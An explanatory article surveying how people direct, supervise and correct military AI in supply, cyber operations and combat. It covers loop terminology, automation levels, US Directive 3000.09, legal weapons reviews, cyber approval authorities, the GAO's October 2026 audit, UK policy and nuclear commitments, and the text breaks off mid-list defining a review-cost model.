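# Human Control of Military AI in Sustainment, Cyber Operations and Combat

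## Three kinds of military work and what human control means

Human control of military artificial intelligence (AI) means the ways people direct, limit, supervise and correct the AI that armed forces use. AI is software that recognises, predicts, plans or chooses where a person would otherwise have to use judgement. Public debate has centred on weapons, and on whether a machine may kill without a person's approval. Armed forces also use AI, or want to, to order parts, sort casualties and defend computer networks. These uses differ from weapons in the consequences of a mistake, the time people have to catch it, and the rules that apply.

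### Sustainment, cyber operations and combat

Sustainment is the work that keeps a force able to fight, including supply, transport, maintenance and medical support. *Joint Logistics* (2023), from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, counts it among seven functions of a joint force, alongside others such as intelligence, protection and "fires" (attacks on targets). It distinguishes sustainment from logistics, the narrower work of planning and running the movement and support of forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Sustainment of Operations* lists personnel support, logistics, medical support, military engineering, finance and contracts as parts of sustainment. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, points to a medical example, a US Army program called APPRAISE-HRI that uses a wounded person's vital signs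 to estimate the risk of severe bleeding.

A simple example of AI in sustainment is a program that predicts which aircraft parts will fail and orders replacements. Captain Christopher Clark, an AI lead in the US Marine Corps, described the need for such forecasts at a conference in San Diego, which AFCEA reported in *Artificial Intelligence May Affect Every Warfighting Function* (2026). When a part breaks and no spare is nearby, he said, getting one to the aircraft can take days or weeks. Delivery companies avoid this delay by predicting orders and stocking their warehouses in advance. Clark wants the same for the Marines, who would also have to track food, ammunition and vehicle breakdowns, in harsher conditions.

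Cyber operations are actions in or through computer networks to reach a military aim. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the subject divides US operations into three kinds: offensive operations, which project power through networks; defensive operations, which protect friendly networks; and the everyday work of building and running the networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The underlying doctrine dates from December 2022 and is unclassified, but only people with a Pentagon access card can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023). A defensive operation may take place on someone else's machines, because US policy includes disrupting an adversary's network when the military suspects hostile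 activity.

In the cyber example, a program monitors the military's own network for malicious software and disconnects any computer on which it detects some.

Officers often use "warfighting" for nearly everything a force does. When asked at the San Diego conference which warfighting functions AI would affect, Major Christopher Teska of the Marine Corps named logistics and predictive maintenance. The narrower sense, which is the one that matters for questions of control, is combat: finding, choosing and attacking targets, and defending against attack. The example here is a drone that completes an attack after losing its radio link. An operator flies it towards enemy positions and picks out a truck on the video feed. Then a jammer breaks the link, and the operator can no longer see the video or call off the attack. The drone's software keeps tracking the truck, steers the drone into it and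 detonates the explosive.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for control refers to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

- With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the particular action.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system, once started, acts with no person able to step in.

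*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), sorted robotic weapons in this way. The terms also apply easily to other software. A supply officer who signs each order for parts is in the loop. If the software sends the orders automatically and she can cancel them, she is on the loop.

Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" because the supervision was so limited. Even Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured what he called lethal autonomous robots, wrote that an override does no good if the operator is a mere rubber stamp. Whether someone is really on the loop therefore depends on how much time and information they have in practice, not just on whether the system has a stop button.

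Official categories do not match the loop terms exactly either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches the terms to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or target groups that a person has selected, corresponds to "in the loop". An autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, corresponds to "out of the loop". A human-supervised weapon falls between the two because its operator can halt an engagement. But Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) pointed out that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes human-supervised weapons, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone whether a person is supervising.

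The drone with the broken link fits two labels at once. A person chose the truck, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous, like a "fire and forget" missile, and a human is nominally in the loop. But once the link is jammed, nobody can step in. If the truck then disappeared behind a building and the software picked another vehicle, the drone would be selecting its own target and would meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, all within the same flight.

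Clark said it is "yet to be determined" whether people in the Marines' human workflows will be on or in the loop.

### Control before and after the action

A further difficulty is that all three labels describe the moment of action, while people do much of their controlling at other times.

People exercise some control before a weapon is used. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes three types of measure: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on the environment in which a force uses it; and human supervision. Only the third concerns a human's place in the loop. For the drone, planners could restrict attacks to military trucks, confine them to a marked area and set a time after which the drone must abort. Testing is also a form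 of advance control. Under US policy, the Congressional Research Service explains, testers must check that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get more input from its operator.

These limits matter most when nobody picks the individual target. According to SIPRI, the main concern about autonomous weapons is that their surroundings trigger them and "the user does not know or choose the specific target". The user does know the type of target, the place and the period, so control depends mostly on how well those three limits are set. Equivalent limits for the other examples include a spending cap for the parts program and a list of servers that the network program may never disconnect.

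People also exercise control afterwards, through audit, repair and discipline. The Joint Chiefs treat audits as a normal part of logistics, generally done by outside organisations for objectivity, and expect staffs to ask regularly what worked, what did not and why. A storekeeper can send back surplus parts, and a technician can reconnect a healthy computer and correct the rule that cut it off.

After a strike, an investigation may change the next flight, but it cannot revive anyone. Human Rights Watch also doubted that discipline would work for fully autonomous weapons, since it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable, and nobody can punish a robot. That argument is strongest when the weapon has found its own target. It is weaker for the drone above because an operator chose the truck and can be held responsible for that choice.

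When we count all three periods, a system with no human in the loop can be under more human control than one with a human in the loop. Suppose engineers have tested the network program for months, allow it to act only on office laptops and review its log every morning, but no one approves its individual actions. The engineers still have more control than a clerk in the loop who approves four hundred orders for parts a day without reading them.

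### Which part of the job is automatic

The loop terms also describe a system as a whole, although software may do some parts of a job and people the others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

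For the levels, they drew on an older ten-point scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action and goes ahead if they don't. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to anyone. Human in the loop is roughly level 5 and human on the loop roughly level 6. If the person doesn't respond because they are asleep, busy or cut off by a jammer, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system acts.

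Clark's account of video surveillance shows how the level of automation can vary within a single system. Analysts spend long hours watching footage. A machine learning model can process all of it instead and flag a few minutes of clips for the analyst to review. Acquisition and analysis are then almost wholly automatic, but people still decide what to do about a clip and carry out that decision. This is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and may recommend an action but does not carry it out. Classifying systems only by who fires the weapon would capture little of this automation.

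The analyst who makes the final decision still depends on the model that first screens the footage. If the model misses a vehicle, the analyst never sees the clip and cannot approve or refuse it. Parasuraman and colleagues warned designers that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The analyst's shift from watching footage to checking flags is an example. It can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cause doubt.

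The three running examples have different profiles on this model. The parts program reads sensors and stock records, forecasts failures and drafts orders automatically, and its owners can leave the final signature to a person without losing much. The network program must be highly automated in all four functions to be of much use. The drone's level of automation changes in flight. Until the link fails, a person makes the decision and software does part of the steering. After that, software does everything that remains.

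### Five factors that bear on how much control a task needs

To decide who should do what, and not just describe who does, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider the effects on human performance, then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its decisions and actions. Military tasks need somewhat finer criteria, and five factors recur in all three domains: how severe an error is, whether people can undo it, how much time they have, whether they can see that something is wrong, and whether an enemy can manipulate the inputs. The three examples compare roughly as follows on these factors.

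| Factor | Program that orders spare parts | Program that cuts off an infected computer | Drone that attacks after losing its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | Usually money and delay; more if an aircraft cannot fly when troops need it | Slight for an office laptop, grave for a server that commanders rely on | Deaths, possibly of civilians or friendly troops |
| Can people undo it? | Mostly, with a new order | Yes, by reconnecting the machine, though the lost service stays lost | No |
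| Time to step in | Hours to weeks | Perhaps seconds, if the infection is spreading | None once the link is down |
| Can a person see that something is wrong? | An absurd order stands out; a forecast that drifts slowly does not | The disconnection is obvious; a false alarm may not be | Not after the video stops |
| Can an enemy manipulate the inputs? | Yes, by altering stock or sensor data | Yes, by planting signs of infection on a healthy machine | Yes, with decoys, disguise and the jamming itself |

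Severity depends more on the task than on the domain, as the laptop and the server show. Reversibility mainly affects when people need to exercise control. They can check an action afterwards if it is easy to reverse, but otherwise they have to check it first. Supervision works only if errors are visible, because a person on the loop who sees nothing wrong will not intervene.

Civilian comparisons tend to leave out deliberate manipulation. A delivery company's forecasts go wrong more or less at random, but a military program has an opponent who searches for the cases its testers missed and saves them for the worst moment. A low average error rate in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of how the program will perform in wartime. Supply systems are also exposed. The Joint Chiefs list growing cyber threats to logistics networks among the trends planners must take into account, and warn that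 adversaries infiltrate ordinary business systems. The enemy even chooses when human control of the drone ends, by switching on the jammer.

### Autonomy pressure and four views

The factors explain why a person might be needed, but commanders also face autonomy pressure, which is anything that makes waiting for a person a disadvantage: little time, lost communications, too few staff, or a faster opponent. Human Rights Watch, which opposes autonomous weapons, acknowledged that militaries value autonomy because it needs less manpower and speeds up the response. The Congressional Research Service adds that autonomous weapons could operate where jamming or distance has cut communications. It also reports that senior US officials have said the United States might be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. Similar pressure exists in sustainment, where the Joint Chiefs want faster logistics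 for global operations. Robitaille finds that armies now bring in autonomous systems more for efficiency than to reduce risk.

Having little time to act makes human control harder to exercise and is also a reason to give it up. Of the three examples, the drone's errors are the most severe and least reversible, but the pressure to let it act without a person is also strongest. A rule based only on the stakes would therefore keep a person in control of the drone, while one based only on the time available would not.

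There are roughly four views of how much human control is appropriate. The first is that control should rise with the stakes of each task. A 2018 US government paper takes a similar position, rejecting any "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) represents the second view, that a person must decide on every use of lethal force and a treaty should guarantee "meaningful human control", meaning enough understanding, time and power to make that decision. The third is that speed should set the level of control, so that machines act alone wherever waiting for a person would mean losing. The fourth is that control must extend to the software behind the weapon, because programs that gather data and propose targets can shape an attack well before anyone approves it.

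## What the rules require in each domain

US rules on autonomy are detailed for weapons and much less detailed for cyber tools and supply software. Higher stakes explain part of the difference, and the rest comes from how the Pentagon divides responsibility. Its policy office oversees autonomy in weapons, its chief information officer writes rules for software, and the armed services certify aircraft. Only the weapons policy directly addresses how much human judgement a machine's action needs.

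### Combat: Directive 3000.09

The central US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they use lethal force. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology work, the research that comes before a weapons program.

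The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or any system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover the program that orders spare parts, the program that cuts off infected computers, or an unarmed drone that finds targets for someone else's missile. On a plain reading, it also does not cover software that ranks targets on a commander's screen.

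The directive allows the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, instead of a single target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition only partly settles whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. They may not attack just any tank in the area, because a general class of target, or even a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group. But the directive leaves open whether a tank that has left the formation still belongs to the group, and how the drones would identify it.

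#### The human-judgement standard

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that humans must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. A commander could meet the standard without seeing the targets, for example by sending a weapon into a defined area for an hour, knowing what it will attack and what else is there.

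The directive also requires the controls to show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one person may supervise.

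Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the standard has lacked a clear definition. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply one in its June 2026 draft defence bill, which would require that operators can supervise a system and intervene, that fail-safes allow manual control, and that the system records its target selection. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

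#### Testing

Besides running the tests against an adapting enemy described in the previous section, testers must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact, and check that the system can withstand cyberattack. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Once a weapon is in use, a software change requires new tests to confirm that safety features still work, and the military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its surroundings that would make earlier results unreliable.

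The directive defines failure broadly, to include operator error, jamming and decoys. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an "acceptable" level while still carrying out the mission. Any weapon that fires carries some risk of an unintended attack.

Applying these rules requires testers, but the 2026 budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds, Liang reports. The Senate draft, however, would make that office responsible for checking autonomous weapons.

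#### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve it. They check, among other things, that the design allows human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the same group must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. They then require demonstrations instead of plans, including proof that the service can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change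 substantially.

Four groups of weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover cases in which a person could hardly approve every shot. Under both, the weapon may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles or drones, and an operator must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

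The drone from the previous section needs no senior review if it only pursues the truck its operator chose. If its makers add a feature that lets it pick another truck after losing the first, it needs both reviews. A software update can therefore change whether a weapon needs senior review. The directive requires officials to document a decision that a weapon is exempt, but the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons advises on that decision only when a service or agency asks. Much therefore depends on the honesty and care of the people who want to field the weapon.

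The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the two rounds of approval. The human-judgement standard, the testing rules and the services' duty to carry out legal reviews still apply, but when review is waived, no senior official outside the service would necessarily check that it had met these requirements.

Congress has added reporting duties, according to the Congressional Research Service. The secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. Legislators can therefore find out what the Pentagon has approved, but these duties do not give them a veto.

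#### The update that President Trump ordered

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text had appeared publicly by 4 December. An unpublished revision may exist, but the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules.

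NSPM-11 suggests what the update might contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised targeting doctrine similarly envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them. But the memorandum also upholds the chain of command and commanders' accountability, and nothing in its public text removes the human-judgement standard.

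### Legal reviews of weapons

Lawyers also review new weapons under separate rules. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, which include the United Kingdom, to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Department of Defense rules require a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review.

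In a legal review of a weapon, the reviewer checks whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether a force can direct it at a lawful target. The review does not clear any particular attack. Under international humanitarian law, commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants in each attack and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A weapon that reviewers approved for use against ships at sea might be unlawful to use in a crowded harbour.

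Legal reviews of weapons that shoot down drones are getting faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that calls for lawyers to finish them within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also bars a service from repeating another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a revision dated 5 November, which has the services send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of its counter-drone task force. Officials must also record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction".

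Ten days is a short time to understand software that distinguishes hostile drones from friendly ones and from passing aircraft, though it may be enough for a net gun. Supervised weapons that defend bases can go without senior review, so the legal review is one of the few checks left for them.

### Cyber operations

Authority to approve offensive cyber operations starts with the president. Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, issued in 2012, required the president's specific approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, whose text is classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The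 secretary can in turn delegate to the head of US Cyber Command. Federal law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation".

These rules govern the operation. The approving official considers the target, the intended effect and the risk of spillover or discovery. If the official approves an operation to disable an enemy's air-defence network, a team could have a specialist type every command. Under the same approval, it could instead release an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human input, to find its own way through the network. The public texts do not limit how many steps the agent may take alone or require that anyone be able to recall it, though a classified order may do so. Directive 3000.09 does not impose these requirements either, because it excludes cyberspace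 capabilities.

Before defensive software runs on the military's own networks, an official accepts its security risk. After that one approval, a program that cuts off infected computers may act thousands of times. Individual commands can set tighter limits, but no published Pentagon-wide rule on autonomy requires them to. If defenders want to disrupt an attacker's machines on someone else's network, they need authority for an operation there, much as an offensive team does.

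#### How the law of war applies to code

The United States and its allies accept that international humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in an armed conflict. The strictest rules on distinguishing targets and limiting civilian harm apply when an operation counts as an "attack". The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats a cyber operation that destroys enemy computer systems as an attack, but generally not one that defaces a government web page or briefly disrupts internet service. Operations that fall short of an attack still need a military reason if they affect civilians. States disagree about the cases in between, such as deleting civilian data without damaging equipment.

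The manual requires reviews of weapons that use cyber capabilities, but it does not treat every cyber capability as a weapon. A program that wipes the controllers of a radar station probably needs a weapons review, while one that only copies files probably does not. The same agent could do both once it is inside a system. Federal law requires the Pentagon to report the combined results of its cyber weapons reviews to Congress every quarter.

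Code is harder to review than hardware because it can change after the review. A missile leaves the factory in roughly the form that lawyers examined, but operators often adapt a cyber tool to a particular network shortly before using it, and an AI agent may write part of its own attack during the operation. Lawyers reviewing such an agent would have to consider the range of things it might do, and therefore the limits that operators can place on it. They would face questions similar to those about human judgement that arise for weapons under Directive 3000.09, but without the directive's procedure for answering them.

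### Sustainment

No US directive sets a level of human judgement for supply or maintenance AI. People keep control through rules about aircraft, hazardous equipment and public money, and most of these rules predate the software.

The rules are strictest for aircraft. Each service has airworthiness authorities that certify designs and assess changes to them. In the US Air Force, a red X in an aircraft's records means that it is unsafe to fly, and only an authorised person may clear the mark. A program may predict that a pump will last another hundred hours, but it cannot clear a red X, so a human inspector still makes the decision that most directly affects the crew.

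For other hazards, engineers use Military Standard 882E, a safety standard that Directive 3000.09 also applies to weapons. They grade software by the worst accident it could cause and by how much control it has. Software gets the highest control grade if it operates dangerous hardware and nothing could intervene in time to prevent an accident. It gets the next grade down if an independent safety mechanism would have time to act. Software that only gives people information for their decisions gets a lower grade still. Software with a higher combined grade needs more code analysis and deeper testing, and department rules require more senior officials to accept more serious remaining risks. The standard is more exact than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it accounts for both the severity of an error and the time available to step in.

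That scheme places few demands on a forecasting program because the program only informs people. If it gradually starts to underestimate wear on a part, it may still meet every safety rule while mechanics come to rely on its forecasts.

Only an authorised contracting officer may sign a contract for the US government, so the parts program cannot lawfully make one with a new supplier by itself. But software can automatically generate requests for items already in government stock. The required signature therefore protects public spending, but nobody has to approve which squadron gets the last spare engine.

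#### AI that writes the software

The newest rule, the Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026 and covers how programmers make and change software. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety. Developers must treat all AI-generated code as "unverified input" and remain fully accountable for it. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, so that others can trace a fault.

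MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that AI-written code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, including checks for subtle bugs. Developers may not paste non-public code or schematics into outside AI services. The instruction is one of the few rules here that can apply to all three domains, because it is not limited to logistics.

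The instruction requires human approval when AI changes safety-critical code, but not when the finished program acts. Suppose an AI tool rewrites the supply code that decides which parts must not run out. If that function is safety-critical, a developer has to approve the new code, but nobody has to approve the ten thousand orders that follow. The instruction does require the department's components to set performance benchmarks for each AI capability and monitor them continuously, which could catch a drifting forecast if someone reads the results. Much also depends on how teams decide which functions are safety-critical. They may treat an inventory table as office software, even though a missing valve can ground an aircraft.

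### Principles for all military AI

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI that apply across the three domains: its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the closest to human control. Designers must make systems able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For weapons, Department of Defense officials must check consistency with the principles during senior review. The parts program and the network program have no equivalent check.

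A 2021 memo turned the principles into six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification, monitoring and staff training. The memo has less force than a directive. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who led a recent government audit of the policy, says it is "not a department instruction".

#### What the October 2026 audit found

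The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, published that audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed 10 officials about 10 projects, including systems for recognising targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

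These answers are weak evidence about military AI as a whole. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses to GAO as of February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. GAO did not draw the 10 projects at random. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes 10 parts of the department answering on 10 selected uses. Even in a random sample, a result of four in 10 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The officials were also reporting on their own work, and some projects were at an early stage. "Identified risks" may even be a good sign, since a team that has found a risk has at least looked for one. The survey does establish that some projects are not in line with the guidelines, by their own officials' account.

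GAO's administrative findings are more troubling and do not depend on that sample. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. In February, the division in charge had filled three of its 10 posts. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to staff the division and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

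#### British rules and other states

The United Kingdom has a more unified system. JSP 936, its November 2024 policy on "dependable" AI in defence, covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, from office software to weapons. Teams must assess a system's risks throughout its life, and riskier systems need approval from more senior people. A logistics tool whose failure could ground a fleet may therefore need higher approval than a minor aid to a weapons crew. The United States sorts systems by type first, and a system that is not a weapon never reaches the most senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09.

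Each main part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a senior officer responsible for AI, and these officers published a joint progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). British policy sets its own flexible standard for weapons, rejecting systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936 is also internal policy, so the ministry judges its own risks, and ministers can change the rules without a vote in Parliament.

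Civilian AI law places few limits on military AI. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive such law, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the declaration is not binding.

### Nuclear weapons

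Several governments have committed to human control over nuclear use in plainer terms than for any other weapon. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

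The word "informing" makes the first two commitments wider than the third. An AI system that reports incoming missiles does not make the launch decision, but a president with a few minutes to respond may have little other information. The American, British and French wording covers at least the critical parts of that warning process, while the wording that Biden and Xi agreed covers only the launch decision.

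None of these statements is a treaty, and no inspector verifies them. Their basis in US policy has also changed. A White House framework of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from critical nuclear actions. NSPM-11 rescinded the national security memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance", so the ban appears to have lapsed. The public text of the replacement has no nuclear clause. By then, Congress had used the defence act for fiscal year 2025 to make it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate draft of June 2026 would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that the draft does not cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator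 Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

### The rules side by side

| Domain | Governing rule | Who must approve | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat: most autonomous weapons (US) | Directive 3000.09; legal review | Three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | Any minimum of time or information for human judgement |
| Combat: semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences (US) | The same directive, without senior review; legal review | Ordinary acquisition officials and lawyers | How far a "specific target group" stretches; outside checks on a claimed exemption |
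| Offensive cyber operations (US) | Presidential Memorandum 13; federal law; the law of war | The president, or the secretary or a commander with delegated authority | In public rules, how far the tool may act alone |
| Defensive cyber operations on own networks (US) | Security authorisation; the 2026 software instruction | The official who accepts the software's security risk; a human reviewer for critical AI-written code | Individual automatic actions |
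| Sustainment (US) | Airworthiness rules; Military Standard 882E; contracting rules; the 2026 software instruction | Aircraft inspectors, officials who accept safety risks, contracting officers, code reviewers | Forecasts, priorities and routine stock requests |
| All three domains (UK) | JSP 936 | A person whose seniority rises with the risk | Enforcement from outside the ministry |
| Nuclear use | National policies and joint statements | In the United States, the president | Verification; AI used in choosing targets |

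## The view that control should rise with the stakes of each task

People who hold this view ask of each task what could go wrong, how badly, and whether a person could prevent it. Aiming a missile therefore calls for more human control than shipping a box of filters, even if similar software could misdirect both. The United States, the United Kingdom and NATO each hold some version of this view, though they disagree about the vocabulary.

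### How its holders make the case

The fullest official argument is in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It explains why the US standard is "appropriate" levels of human judgement instead of a fixed level. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and between functions of the same weapon, because computers perform some functions better than people do. Its examples are the defensive systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can strike incoming missiles or other projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. The United States expects autonomy to be the more appropriate choice in more situations as engineers improve such functions.

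Much of the American case depends on separating judgement from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, if all he does is press a button whenever the weapon recommends a strike. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is an example of the reverse. It briefly takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, does what the pilot would have wanted, and returns control once the danger has passed.

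Setting limits in advance also counts as judgement, for example when engineers make a weapon respond only to signals that enemy radars emit and civilian objects generally do not. The United States therefore regards control as useful when it helps commanders hit their intended targets and spare civilians, but says it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person can provide it by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, and the ministry chooses case by case. Its example is a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. But the ministry says that more autonomy does not necessarily make a system more capable,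 and its default is to have people and machines work as a team.

The British policy is more explicit about stakes than the American paper. Under the policy, people should accept responsibility for a system only if they are satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". This standard applies to everything from back-office software to weapons. The American paper deals only with weapons, but it applies a similar idea to testing, which should be in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended attack or a loss of control.

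NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles of responsible use for all types of AI application: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under responsibility and accountability, allies commit to developing and using AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Governability, as in the Pentagon's principles, includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An ally could follow these principles while requiring a signature for every air strike but not for routine supply orders. In its separate plan for autonomous systems, NATO also expects allies to manage "different levels of autonomy" but does not prescribe one.

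Some supporters of stricter limits accept part of this reasoning. In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for such limits, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argued against a uniform set of rules for all autonomous weapons. A weapon that looks for targets of opportunity in a town raises different problems from one that intercepts rockets. They thought milder forms of control might be enough for certain defensive systems and for weapons that operate in very limited surroundings.

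### When review is worth its cost

None of these documents gives a method for working out how much control a task needs. A simple model can make the reasoning exact. Take a single output of a machine, such as an order or a recommendation, and ask whether a person should review it before it takes effect. The answer depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the output is wrong;
- *q*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches;
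- *L*, the loss from a wrong output that nobody can undo;
- *f*, the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects;
- *B*, the cost of each wrong rejection;
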